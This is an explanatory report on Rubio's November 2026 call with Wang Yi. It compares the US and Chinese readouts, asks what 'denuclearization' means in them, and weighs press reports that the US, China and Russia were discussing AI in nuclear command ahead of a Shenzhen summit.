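# Rubio's November 2026 call with Wang Yi and the proposed US–China–Russia talks on nuclear weapons and AI

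## What was the call about, and who took part?

On Wednesday 11 November 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, spoke by phone to prepare two coming meetings between their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The US account of the call mentioned a possible leaders' meeting with Russia and the goal of denuclearization, a word Trump uses in an unusual way. The Chinese account mentioned neither. Eight days after the call, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen. The mention of artificial intelligence comes from a separate press report, in which unnamed sources described the agenda for that meeting.

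Rubio and Wang Yi spoke by phone on 11 November 2026. China's state news agency, Xinhua, published *Chinese FM holds positive, constructive phone talks with Rubio on China-U.S. ties* (2026) at 00:16 on 12 November, with a dateline of the 11th. The Malaysian daily The Star published *Rubio raises US-China-Russia trilateral in phone call with Wang* (2026) online on the afternoon of Friday 13 November. (A trilateral is a meeting or negotiation of three parties, here the United States, China and Russia.) The dates are easy to confuse because the White House confirmed that same Friday that the three leaders would meet, according to CBS News' *Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping expected to meet in first-ever trilateral* (2026).

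Almost everything public about the call comes from two readouts. A readout is a government's published summary of a diplomatic conversation, with content and wording chosen to suit that government. For example, Xinhua's *Chinese FM holds phone talks with Rubio on high-level interactions* (2026), about an earlier call between the two men on 17 September, has four short paragraphs. They give Wang's views on the relationship and one line about an exchange on the Middle East "and other issues", but include nothing Rubio said in reply.

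### Two officials and two trips

Rubio is secretary of state and, as Open Magazine's *Rubio-Wang call puts Trump-Xi-Putin summit in focus* (2026) notes, also Trump's national security adviser. In the second job he coordinates foreign and defense policy inside the White House. Most administrations give these jobs to two people, and a foreign government preparing a summit has to deal with both, but in November 2026 Beijing could reach both offices with one call.

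Wang also sits on the Political Bureau of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, a body of roughly two dozen people at the top of the Party. Xinhua gives that title in its reports of his calls with Rubio. The seat outranks his post as foreign minister because the Party directs the ministries. The State Department's text refers to him as "the Director", presumably because he also heads the Party's central foreign-affairs office. Both men were therefore closer to their presidents than foreign ministers usually are, which is some reason to take the call seriously as summit preparation, though neither could bind his president to anything.

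China asked for the call, according to a State Department statement that Free Press Journal's *Marco Rubio & Wang Yi Discuss Trump's China Visit* (2026) relayed from the Indian agency ANI. This is compatible with The Star's headline, which credits Rubio with raising the three-way meeting. China was a week away from hosting a summit and had plenty of ordinary reasons to call, so we can't infer from the request whether Beijing wanted to talk about Russia.

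The routine part of the call concerned two presidential trips. Trump was about to travel to Shenzhen for the leaders' meeting of APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of economies around the Pacific) on 18 and 19 November. Xi was to travel to Florida in December for the summit of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. The State Department gave both trips as the reason for the call, according to the Reuters report *China’s foreign minister says call with Rubio was ‘positive and constructive’* (Brunnstrom and Bu, 2026). In Beijing's version, Wang spoke of the two countries supporting each other as hosts. With the visits about a month apart, a quarrel at the first summit could easily have spoiled the second. Russia also belongs to APEC, which is how it came to be involved in preparations between the United States and China.

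Calls between Rubio and Wang had become routine in 2026. They spoke on 30 April, two weeks before Trump went to Beijing, and Wang urged both sides to prepare well for the coming high-level agenda, according to *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with U.S. Secretary of State* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). They spoke again on 30 June and on 17 September, shortly before Xi went to Washington. In the September call, Wang again talked of preparing "the next stage of high-level exchanges". The 11 November call came a week before the APEC summit in Shenzhen. It differed from the earlier calls in that the American readout mentioned Russia.

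### From the Beijing summit to the call

Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first visit to China by a US president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two leaders adopted a formula for relations between their countries, "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which both governments repeated in November. The formula was the visit's main public result, and *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026), a news brief from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counted few specific public commitments besides it. On the 30 June call, Wang said the formula sets the direction of relations for "the next three years and beyond", according to the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

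Nuclear policy specialists use "strategic stability" for a condition in which no nuclear power expects to gain by striking first. The formula of May 2026 uses the phrase much more loosely. When Wang expanded on it in September, he spoke of equality and mutual benefit, managing differences and respecting each other's core interests, none of which is about warheads. Both readouts of the November call repeat the formula, which shows that the two governments still wanted a calm relationship, but not that they had agreed on anything nuclear.

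Xi made his return visit to Washington in September, and Wang later called it "smooth and successful". It produced one small, concrete result, a two-month extension of a trade truce that was due to run out in November. Tariffs, Chinese purchases of American goods, exports of rare earths (metals that electronics and weapons makers need) and restrictions on technology all remained in dispute. Brunnstrom and Bu judge that the year's summits had steadied relations but done little to narrow the broad differences. The extension carried the truce past Shenzhen and Florida but only to January, which gave both sides a reason to keep the autumn meetings friendly.

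The nuclear proposal dates from October, when Trump said he was open to three-way arms control talks with Xi and Putin. Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type or deployment of weapons, usually with a way to check compliance. New START, a US–Russian treaty signed in 2010, is the standard example. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. China has never been party to a treaty of that kind, and in October its Foreign Ministry rejected the idea of joining three-way negotiations.

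On 19 October Rubio said that a meeting of the three leaders at APEC was under discussion, according to *Рубио заявил о возможности встречи Трампа с Путиным и Си Цзиньпином* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The Wall Street Journal reported that Putin had proposed the meeting as a place to discuss ending the war in Ukraine, so it had at least two backers with different purposes before Beijing had publicly agreed to it.

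Trump spoke about it again to reporters in Florida on Sunday 8 November. According to the Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, *Trump thinks he will meet Xi and Putin at China APEC summit* (2026), he expected one of his meetings in Shenzhen to be with Putin and Xi. "We're talking a lot of things, including denuclearisation," he said, before turning to the war in Iran. He hedged the expectation with "I think" and mentioned nuclear weapons as only one of several subjects.

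Two days later, at a meeting of the G7 foreign ministers in Paris, Rubio told reporters that the United States was working to arrange the three-way meeting and set it up properly, and that he hoped for good news soon. *Рубио рассказал о подготовке встречи Путина, Си и Трампа* (Kashevarova, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster's news site, adds that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had said the day before that all three governments were exchanging views about it. Rubio, who would speak to Wang the next day, also said that Trump wanted the meeting in order to discuss nuclear weapons, according to Lenta.ru's *Рубио рассказал о позиции Трампа по встрече с Путиным и Си Цзиньпином* (2026). That was narrower than the list of topics Trump had given two days earlier.

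Li and Li (2026) report in *World eyes on key topics, potential trilateral talks at APEC meeting*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that between 1 and 12 November the Foreign Ministry's spokespeople took five questions about the meeting and answered each time that China was "in communication with relevant parties". They acknowledged that talks about a meeting were under way, but did not say what it would cover.

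When Rubio and Wang spoke on 11 November, Washington was promoting a meeting of the three countries' leaders and had given nuclear arms talks as a purpose. Moscow was willing to take part, while Beijing would confirm only that it was in talks. The White House announced the meeting on 13 November, and Beijing followed on 16 November, according to *Trump to discuss nuclear arms, wars with Putin and Xi* in Hürriyet Daily News. Boak and Price of the Associated Press describe the 19 November session as the first time the leaders of the three countries had sat down together, in *Nuclear arms and ending wars in Iran and Ukraine*.

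### What "denuclearization" could mean

In diplomacy, "denuclearization" usually means removing nuclear weapons from a particular country or region. At his 2018 summit with Trump in Singapore, for example, Kim Jong Un committed North Korea to work toward the "complete denuclearization" of the Korean Peninsula. Washington took this to mean North Korea's weapons, but North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, said in December 2018 that it also meant completely eliminating the American nuclear threat to Korea.

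Trump uses "denuclearization" to mean cuts by the large nuclear powers themselves. In October he said that arms control talks among three nuclear states would focus on denuclearization, and on 14 November CBS News gave his aim for Shenzhen as "reducing nuclear arsenals". Journalists have rendered the term inconsistently. Hürriyet Daily News wrote "nuclear disarmament", while Reuters reported the October remark twice within a few days, giving the focus of the talks as "denuclearisation" the first time and "nuclear weapons" the second. These phrases have different meanings. A cut from 1,550 deployed warheads to 1,000 would reduce a country's arsenal but leave it as much a nuclear power as before.

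The difference matters because the State Department said that Rubio and Wang had agreed on the value of leaders' talks to advance "peace and denuclearization", but did not say whose weapons it meant. If Wang did agree to something like that and understood the word as Trump did, he was accepting that Xi might discuss limits on China's own arsenal. That would have been a notable shift, because only weeks earlier his ministry had called it "neither fair, reasonable nor realistic" to ask China into three-way disarmament negotiations. If he had in mind North Korea, or Iran, whose war Trump had mentioned at the same time, he was conceding nothing, since the weapons or nuclear program would be another country's.

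A third possibility is the distant goal of a world without nuclear weapons. China, Russia and the United States have all belonged for decades to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges its members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith but sets no deadline, so a Chinese minister can endorse that goal without taking on a new obligation.

Trump's earlier remarks and Rubio's in Paris make the first sense by far the most likely American meaning, but they don't show what Wang understood or accepted. The American sentence could be accurate word for word even if the two men had entirely different weapons in mind. It therefore doesn't establish that China made a concession on arms control, nor does Beijing's refusal of such talks in October show that the sentence was invented.

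Nuclear risk reduction, which is often treated as part of "denuclearization", covers steps that make an accidental or mistaken nuclear war less likely but leave the arsenals as they are, such as hotlines between capitals and advance notice of missile launches. In a more recent example, Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, met at the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement did not remove or limit any warheads or require China to reveal how many it had. A government that refuses arms control can still agree to risk reduction, as China did in Lima. A rule about AI and nuclear launch decisions would also count as risk reduction.

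## What did Washington and Beijing each say about the call?

The American and Chinese readouts of the 11 November call both mention the coming summits and the formula about strategic stability, but they have little else in common. The Chinese readout mostly summarizes what Wang told Rubio and includes nothing that Rubio told Wang.

### The two texts

The State Department posted its readout on X. It covers China's request for the call, the two presidential trips, and the May formula. Rubio and Wang "recalled" their presidents' commitment to that formula, "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to the readout as quoted by Brunnstrom and Bu. The readout also reports that they agreed on the value of leaders' talks, including at a possible three-way meeting with Russia.

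Beijing's readout, in Xinhua's Chinese version, has two paragraphs. The first describes the call as positive and constructive, with an in-depth exchange on relations between the two countries and contacts between their presidents. In the second, Wang says the presidents had agreed to add substance to what Xinhua calls in English "a new vision of China-U.S. relations". The Chinese word for "vision" here is closer to "positioning", and it refers to the May formula. China's Foreign Ministry used the same word when Rubio and Wang met in Manila on 22 July. Its summary, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), credits the two presidents with having "defined the positioning" in Beijing. Wang then described the current stability as hard-won and China's policy as steady, and ended with a list of things China was willing to do.

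| Point | State Department | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the call | China | Not stated |
| Summits | Trump's trip to APEC, Xi's trip to the G20 | Each country to support the other as host |
| May formula | Recalled, with "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | China wants it to "deliver results" |
| Taiwan | Absent | Not named; "differences and sensitive issues" |
| Denuclearization | One goal of leaders' conversations | Absent |
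| Russia | A "potential" three-way leaders' meeting | Absent |
| Artificial intelligence | Absent | Absent |
| Who brought up Russia | Not stated | Subject absent |

China's Foreign Ministry uses the stock phrase "upon request" for calls that the other government asked for, as it did for the call of 24 January 2025, in Rubio's first week in office. The November readout doesn't include the phrase, which is consistent with the American statement that China requested the call. This is weak evidence, because the phrase is also missing from the ministry's opening lines on the calls of September and October 2025 and of April and June 2026, and China may not have requested all of those.

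The two governments also attach slightly different words to the formula. Washington uses respect, fairness and reciprocity. When Wang spoke to Rubio in September, the Chinese headline carried by National Business Daily (2026), a financial newspaper, used equality, respect and reciprocity. The Trump administration often uses "fairness" when discussing trade, while "equality" concerns the standing of the two countries. One word in a translated list is weak evidence, but the difference suggests that each side was still describing the relationship in its own terms six months after adopting a common name for it.

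Wang's "sensitive issues" almost certainly include Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. Yang Xiyu, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, told Li and Li that Taiwan was China's core concern, followed by American trade restrictions and the stability of supply chains. Unusually, Beijing's readout, issued a week before Xi was due to host Trump, doesn't name the island. In *China 5*, the Asia Society, an American institution that follows Chinese politics, had headed its note on the April call "Wang–Rubio Call Spotlights Taiwan". In early July, National Business Daily ran a readout of a Rubio–Wang call, probably the one of 30 June, under a headline in which Wang urged Washington to treat Taiwan with the utmost caution.

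### What the American sentence commits China to

Most of the coverage of the call is based on one sentence in the State Department's post. The department wrote that Rubio and Wang "agreed on the importance" of serious talks between leaders in pursuit of "goals such as peace and denuclearization", "including at any potential" three-way summit with Russia.

On this wording, the two men agreed only that something is important. They did not agree to hold a three-way meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin, to put nuclear weapons on its agenda or to open negotiations about them. A foreign ministry that had secured any of those things would normally announce it plainly, with a phrase like "agreed to hold" or "agreed to begin talks on". The words "any potential" leave open whether the meeting would happen, and "including" makes it only one setting among several. Trump and Xi already had two chances to talk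 without Putin, in Shenzhen and in Florida.

Wang could have accepted all of this without changing his earlier positions. On 30 April he had called diplomacy between heads of state the "stabilizing anchor" of the relationship, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so he would readily agree that leaders' conversations matter. The sentence is also consistent with Beijing's refusal in October to join three-way disarmament negotiations, because two or three presidents can discuss nuclear weapons without negotiating limits on them.

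According to the State Department, Wang accepted that denuclearization could come up if the three leaders met. China's spokespeople had not gone that far in public and would confirm only that Beijing was discussing a meeting. If the State Department's account is accurate, Wang was slightly more open about the agenda but made no concessions on weapons.

Some news organizations reworded the sentence in ways that made China seem more committed, though none of the changes looks deliberate. Brunnstrom and Bu wrote that "the leaders" had agreed, which could be read as Trump and Xi rather than the two ministers. Free Press Journal changed "goals" to "shared objectives". The Jerusalem Post ran the same Reuters story as *Chinese FM had 'positive' call with Marco Rubio*, and the headline above the text referred to a "potential trilateral agreement", where the State Department had written of a potential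 meeting. Li and Li quoted the sentence correctly in the Global Times, but later shortened it to say that the two sides "agreed on" a potential meeting with Russia.

Neither government reported who brought up Russia. The American verbs, "recalled" and "agreed", describe things the two men did together, and the Chinese readout leaves the subject out. The verb in The Star's headline, "Rubio raises", therefore comes from neither readout, but it is a sensible guess. Rubio had promoted the meeting in Paris on Tuesday, the day before the call, saying, "We think it should be possible," according to a first Reuters report on the call, The Straits Times' *China’s foreign minister says call with US’ Rubio was ‘positive and constructive’* (2026). He probably mentioned it again on Wednesday, but Wang could equally have raised it himself, for example to ask what Washington expected the host to arrange.

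### Which readout came first

The State Department released its readout roughly four to nine hours after China did. Xinhua's Chinese text is time-stamped 23:04 in Beijing, which was 10:04 a.m. in Washington. When The Straits Times updated its story at 1:53 p.m. Washington time, Reuters was still reporting that Washington had issued no immediate readout. By 7:18 p.m., the Russian business daily Kommersant was quoting the American post in *США и Китай считают важным проведение трехсторонних встреч с участием России* (Kommersant, 2026).

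Brunnstrom and Bu correctly call China's readout the "earlier" one and write that it did not mention denuclearization talks or a summit with Russia. Xinhua published it before the Americans made their claim, so the omission could not have been a reply to Washington, though it could reflect Beijing's discomfort with the subject.

The State Department published its account several hours after Beijing's, so officials had time to see that the Chinese version didn't mention Russia. They still included a sentence about Russia, perhaps to put on record a point that Beijing had left out, or perhaps because they had drafted the text earlier and saw no reason to change it.

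Beijing's later response is better evidence of whether Wang agreed than its earlier omission. China's Foreign Ministry has contradicted American accounts before, as in April 2025, when it denied Trump's statement that Xi had telephoned him. After the November call, the Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group, printed the American sentence on the evening of 12 November and did not dispute it. This makes it less likely that the State Department invented Wang's agreement, but it doesn't make the sentence a Chinese position. Beijing was due to host a summit within the week and had good reason to avoid a public quarrel over a sentence that didn't commit it to anything.

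### How earlier calls compare

Beijing's readouts seldom cover both sides of a conversation, as the September 2026 text showed, so its readout of the 11 November call was likely to omit anything Rubio said. That it left out Russia and denuclearization is therefore less significant than it would otherwise be.

The January 2025 call was one exception. According to the Chinese readout, Rubio said that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. The State Department's readout left that out and included his serious concern about China's coercion of Taiwan, which was missing from the Chinese version. Rubio may well have said both things, since both were established American policy, and each government published the part it wanted people to read.

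In September 2025 the two governments' accounts differed in tone. Wang complained to Rubio that negative American statements and actions had damaged China's legitimate rights, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The lines of the American statement that Reuters quoted in Deccan Herald didn't mention this complaint. According to those lines, Rubio stressed "open and constructive communication" and the two men discussed global and regional issues.

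The next call took place on 27 October 2025, only days before the two presidents were due to meet in Busan, South Korea. The two governments' accounts of it were much closer, and neither government publicized a grievance. The State Department said that the two men had discussed the importance of the US–China relationship and the coming summit, as quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Rubio discusses preparations for leaders' meeting with Wang Yi*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave a longer account of Wang's remarks on the same two subjects, in which he called the presidents' contacts the relationship's "most valuable strategic asset".

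The two sides also described the presidents' Beijing summit of May 2026 differently. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* describes how the White House focused on economic ties, while Wang put the broader strategic understanding first. It was Trump who brought up nuclear weapons publicly, when he told reporters on Air Force One about a conversation on arms control and presented it as only a beginning. So the November call was the second time in six months that the public heard about US–Chinese nuclear talks from the American side.

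In three of these four pairs of readouts (January 2025, September 2025 and May 2026), at least one government left out or played down something the other had stressed. Four is a small number, and the September 2025 comparison relies on excerpts. Still, the two governments' readouts of a Rubio–Wang call usually differed, so the November gap needs no special explanation in terms of nuclear policy.

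The American readout departed from the State Department's usual practice. The two readouts from autumn 2025 said the ministers had "discussed" general subjects such as bilateral issues, regional issues and an upcoming meeting. In November 2026 the department named a specific and contested goal involving Russia and wrote that Wang had agreed. Officials choose such verbs carefully, because a foreign ministry can object to "agreed" much more easily than to "discussed". Washington evidently wanted the three-way meeting and its nuclear theme in the news that week. Beijing's silence was ordinary, so the change in the American readout is more likely to explain why the two accounts differ.

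Beijing's silence on the proposed talks is also only limited evidence against the State Department's account. The November text doesn't name Taiwan, which China still cares about, so leaving a subject out doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing rejected it.

### How the press and analysts read it

Russian outlets reported the call most enthusiastically. Kommersant's headline was that the United States and China considered three-way meetings with Russia important, and Lenta.ru reported that the two countries had declared the importance of such talks. Petrov went furthest, in *Рубио и Ван И поддержали идею саммита с Россией по ядерному разоружению* ("Rubio and Wang Yi supported the idea of a summit with Russia on nuclear disarmament", 2026), published on the site of the state broadcaster's news program Vesti. For Chinese readers, the Russian state agency Sputnik published *中美外长强调无核化谈判的重要性* (2026),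 which reported that both foreign ministers had stressed the importance of denuclearization talks.

All four relied on the State Department's post, and none had a Chinese source for China's endorsement. Their headlines drop the words "any potential" and attribute the statement equally to both governments, though only Washington had published it. Two of the articles include details that undercut their headlines. Petrov quotes Peskov, who had spoken only of a "hypothetical readiness" for a three-way meeting, and Sputnik cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report that Washington and Beijing had not yet agreed on arrangements for it. The story has an obvious appeal for Moscow because it shows the two larger powers wanting Russia in the talks.

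The Singaporean broadcaster CNA stayed closest to the evidence. Its headline, *US says China agreed importance of leader-level talks to advance denuclearisation* (2026), attributes the account to the US and does not say that a meeting will take place.

Bloomberg, as Li and Li report, led with the prospect of the three-way meeting and wrote that the call "adds momentum" to it. That claim holds up fairly well, whatever exactly Wang agreed to. Washington had moved from talking to reporters about the meeting to talking to the host's foreign minister, and two days later the White House confirmed that the leaders would meet. The call may have helped bring that about, or the decision may already have been taking shape through other channels, with Rubio and Wang only touching on it. The readouts don't show which. Open Magazine also saw momentum but noted that Beijing's account left important questions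 unanswered, which is fair because the account doesn't mention the meeting.

The Chinese analysts whom Li and Li interviewed attributed the gap to the two countries' different priorities. Zhang Jiadong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, said that China, as host, wanted productive exchanges among the leaders, while the United States wanted to use the gathering for its own agenda. He said Washington's interest in the three-way meeting came partly from a desire for diplomatic wins. Yang was more generous, saying that Washington might hope to revive channels of dialogue and limit the risks in its relations with Russia and in the war in Ukraine.

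Both men were speaking to a Party newspaper and could hardly have criticized Beijing, so their account of American motives deserves some caution. Zhang took Wang's phrase about handling differences properly as an early signal to Washington to deal with risks before they grew, but it may be routine. A Global Times headline in July had Wang urging the United States to "properly manage differences", and the phrase would fit almost any month of US–Chinese relations. The earlier readouts do support the analysts' main point, that each government published what it cared about most.

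Neither analyst challenged the State Department's sentence, and both treated the three-way meeting as an American and Russian project that China would host. They discussed its possible purposes in terms of prestige, Ukraine and relations between Washington and Moscow. Li and Li don't quote either analyst on China's nuclear weapons.

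## Did Rubio raise artificial intelligence?

Neither government's account of the call shows that Rubio raised artificial intelligence with Wang. Brunnstrom and Bu and Free Press Journal quoted or paraphrased parts of the State Department's readout. Those parts name peace and denuclearization as goals for leaders' talks, but they don't mention "artificial intelligence" or "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for all AI since September. Xinhua's text doesn't mention AI either.

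Brunnstrom and Bu end their story about the call with a paragraph on a US–China dialogue about AI, so they had the subject in mind and would surely have quoted Rubio and Wang on it if the State Department's readout had included such remarks. The lack of any such quote is good evidence that the department left AI out. It is much weaker evidence that the two men never discussed AI, since the American and Chinese readouts are both selective.

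The link between the three-way meeting and AI comes from a newspaper report published on the day of the call.

### The South China Morning Post report

On 11 November the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language daily in Hong Kong, reported that China, Russia and the United States were trying to settle an agenda on AI and nuclear weapons in time for the APEC summit. It cited unnamed sources.

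Those sources were almost certainly not describing the call. The Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az had published a summary of the article, *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах* (Zerkalo.az, 2026), by 1:35 p.m. Beijing time, and Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) followed seven minutes later. It was not yet 1 a.m. in Washington. The State Department dates the call to 11 November, so the article came out before Rubio and Wang spoke, unless they spoke just after midnight Washington time.

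The sources described several weeks of consultations on the agenda and protocol for a possible leaders' meeting. Officials were focusing on subjects on which the three countries could agree, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command and control. This consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Working groups had discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. One source said China saw progress on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States.

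The fullest summary is Lavrentyeva's (2026) *Россия, США и Китай обсуждают контроль над ИИ в сфере ядерных вооружений*, on Vesti, the Russian state broadcaster's news site. She mentions another possible agreement, a ban on using AI for cyberattacks against nuclear command, control and communications. This would restrict what a country does to its rivals' systems, whereas keeping a human in charge of launch decisions concerns how it runs its own.

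Lavrentyeva also reports that Washington favored tighter control over the nuclear weapons of all three countries, while Beijing proposed more transparency about the use of nuclear arsenals as an alternative to negotiations on strategic stability. "Transparency" presumably means explaining when a country would use its weapons, not disclosing how many it has. A rule on AI would be a form of risk reduction, so it would fit fairly well between these positions.

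Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reports that the war in Ukraine and the denuclearization of North Korea had dropped off the list of possible topics. Kim (2026) is slightly less firm in *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중*, an article for the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, writing that these sensitive issues had effectively given way to questions of global governance, on which the three countries could agree more easily.

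If North Korea was off the three-way agenda by 11 November, the State Department probably didn't have North Korean weapons in mind when it linked "denuclearization" to a meeting with Russia. The claim about Ukraine is harder to reconcile with other reporting. Putin had reportedly proposed the meeting to discuss that war, and press accounts after the White House's announcement still reported that Trump planned to discuss wars as well as nuclear arms. Perhaps officials had dropped Ukraine from the topics for a joint text but still expected the presidents to discuss it.

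### What changed in the retelling

The SCMP article spread quickly in Russian, Chinese and Korean, and some summaries made the talks look more advanced than it had reported. An item from the Russian state broadcaster RT, *SCMP* (2026), quotes the newspaper as writing that the talks "may lead" to an agreement on controlling AI in nuclear arsenals. Kommersant presented such an agreement as the purpose of the talks rather than a possible result.

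The translations also differed on "protocol", which in English can mean either the ceremonial arrangements for a visit or a formal document attached to a treaty. Kim used the Korean word for ceremonial arrangements, which is surely right, because diplomats preparing a leaders' meeting have to settle seating as well as the agenda. Sputnik's Chinese version used the word for a treaty document, so its readers could easily have concluded that the three governments were already drafting one. The opening sentence of Sputnik's version, though not the headline, also placed the AI talks in the field of nuclear energy.

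All six outlets credit the SCMP, so their coverage rests on a single report. A reader searching for the story on 11 November would have found it in at least three languages and might have mistaken that for independent confirmation.

### How reliable the unnamed sources were

It is unclear from the summaries which government the sources worked for or whether they sat in the working groups. At least one explained Beijing's motives, which may suggest that this source was close to the Chinese side. Such a person would have had a reason to emphasize AI, since it made China look constructive about nuclear weapons and drew attention away from its refusal to discuss cuts. An American or Russian official could have had other reasons to talk. Such motives could have affected which topic the sources described as central, though they don't make the account false.

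The SCMP had published a similar forecast three years earlier. Shortly before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, it cited unidentified sources who expected the two presidents to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The summit instead produced an agreement to hold talks on the risks and safety of AI.

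Before the 2023 summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control. The Lima statement on human control came a year later, after months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks, according to Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). The 2023 forecast was right about the general subject but too optimistic about how soon the two countries would agree and how much they would promise.

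The 2026 report was about as accurate. The three leaders' declaration of 19 November affirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and didn't mention the war in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Both points fit what the sources had described. The declaration contained no rule on AI, but the SCMP had written only that the talks might lead to one.

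These matches make it slightly more likely that the sources knew something about the preparations. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France had already signed a statement against nuclear war in January 2022, so anyone could have guessed that the first three would repeat it. The claim about Ukraine was a better test because it went against what Putin reportedly wanted. Officials probably did discuss AI in nuclear command before the summit, but it is less clear that AI was the main topic.

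### What officials said on the record

Sputnik ended its item on AI with Peskov's remark, from early that week, that the three governments were exchanging views. The remark confirms one part of what the SCMP's sources said, that the three governments were discussing an agenda. It doesn't confirm that AI came up, because Peskov named no subject in Sputnik's account, though its placement in an item on AI makes it look like confirmation of the story.

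Peskov also said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that the Chinese authorities opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant. A Russian official's account of China's position calls for some caution, but this one agrees with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's refusal in October to join three-way disarmament negotiations.

The remark also makes the AI story more plausible. Officials who had to prepare a nuclear result for the three presidents without discussing reductions would naturally have turned to human control over nuclear weapons, which China had already accepted in Lima. This explains why the three governments might have chosen AI, but it doesn't show that they did.

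Trump, Rubio and Beijing's spokespeople didn't mention AI in their quoted remarks about the meeting. The Russian diplomat Andrei Rudenko said on 23 October that the agenda should not be one-sided, according to a headline on Vesti's site. His remark suggests that Moscow expected to argue about the topics.

Sputnik, RT and Vesti, three of the outlets that repeated the SCMP's story, belong to the Russian state and can easily ask the Kremlin for comment, but none quoted an official confirming that AI was on the agenda. That is a reason to treat the item as unconfirmed as of 11 November, but only a weak reason to doubt it, because governments seldom confirm individual topics while still negotiating them.

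### The separate US–China dialogue on AI

The United States and China also had a two-way dialogue on AI, which did have official backing. Washington announced it after Xi's visit in September, together with a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would advance the dialogue. He added that they should have no illusions about their differences, as Brunnstrom and Bu report.

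The dialogue was to cover the risks of AI in general, while the two countries kept competing to lead in it. Those risks could include an AI system that causes damage across a border, for which an incident channel would be useful. These descriptions do not limit the dialogue to military uses or include Russia. The Treasury secretary spoke for the dialogue, which also suggests that it was not closely tied to nuclear command, since in Washington that is mainly the responsibility of the president and the Defense Department.

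The three-way idea was much narrower. According to the SCMP's sources, AI in nuclear systems was one possible subject for a single meeting that included Russia. The two could overlap, since American and Chinese officials could discuss nuclear command in their own dialogue, as their presidents had done in Lima. But progress in one wouldn't imply progress in the other.

The US–China AI dialogue and the proposed three-way talks are easy to confuse, largely because news of both came out within about two days. Bessent spoke about the AI dialogue on Tuesday, the same day as Rubio's remarks in Paris and a day before the SCMP's report and the call. Sputnik's Chinese service ran an item on Bessent's dialogue at 12:23 p.m. and another on AI and nuclear weapons at 1:42 p.m., which linked to the first. Brunnstrom and Bu's story covers the call, denuclearization, Russia and AI, but its sentence on AI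 concerns only the dialogue with China.

An American cabinet member had publicly committed his government to an AI dialogue with China, but the report of three-way talks on AI in nuclear command relied on anonymous sources. Confusing the two makes the three-way proposal look more official than it was.

### Grading the claims

| Claim | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Rubio and Wang agreed that leaders' talks matter for denuclearization | State Department readout | Stated by one government |
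| The three governments were exchanging views on an agenda | Peskov | Stated by a government |
| China opposed putting nuclear disarmament on the agenda | Peskov, on China's position | Stated by another government |
| Washington and Beijing would advance a dialogue on AI | Bessent | Stated by a government |
| Officials of the three countries discussed AI in nuclear command | SCMP | Reported from unnamed sources |
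| They considered a ban on AI cyberattacks against nuclear command systems | SCMP, as relayed by Lavrentyeva | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Ukraine and North Korea were off the agenda | SCMP, as relayed by Kommersant | Reported from unnamed sources |
| AI in nuclear command was an American proposal | Trump's and Rubio's push for the meeting, joined to the SCMP report | Inferred |
| Rubio raised AI with Wang | The readout's mention of Russia, joined to the SCMP report | Inferred |

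Rubio probably brought up the three-way meeting, and officials preparing it had probably discussed AI. But he could have pressed for the meeting without going through its agenda, especially if working groups had been handling the details for weeks. With the summit only a week away, Rubio may well have mentioned AI, but the public evidence doesn't show that he did.

There is even less evidence that AI was an American proposal. The SCMP's sources said all three governments were looking for common ground but, in the accounts that other outlets relayed, didn't say that any of them had suggested AI. The American aim they described was tighter control over nuclear weapons.

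## Why does Beijing refuse three-way nuclear disarmament talks?

Beijing's main stated reason is that its arsenal is about an eighth the size of the American or Russian one. It also says that China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and that the countries with the most warheads should make deep cuts before anyone else joins. These objections are stronger against some kinds of treaty than others. Another reason, which Beijing mentions less often, is that any treaty with inspections would force it to reveal an arsenal it keeps secret.

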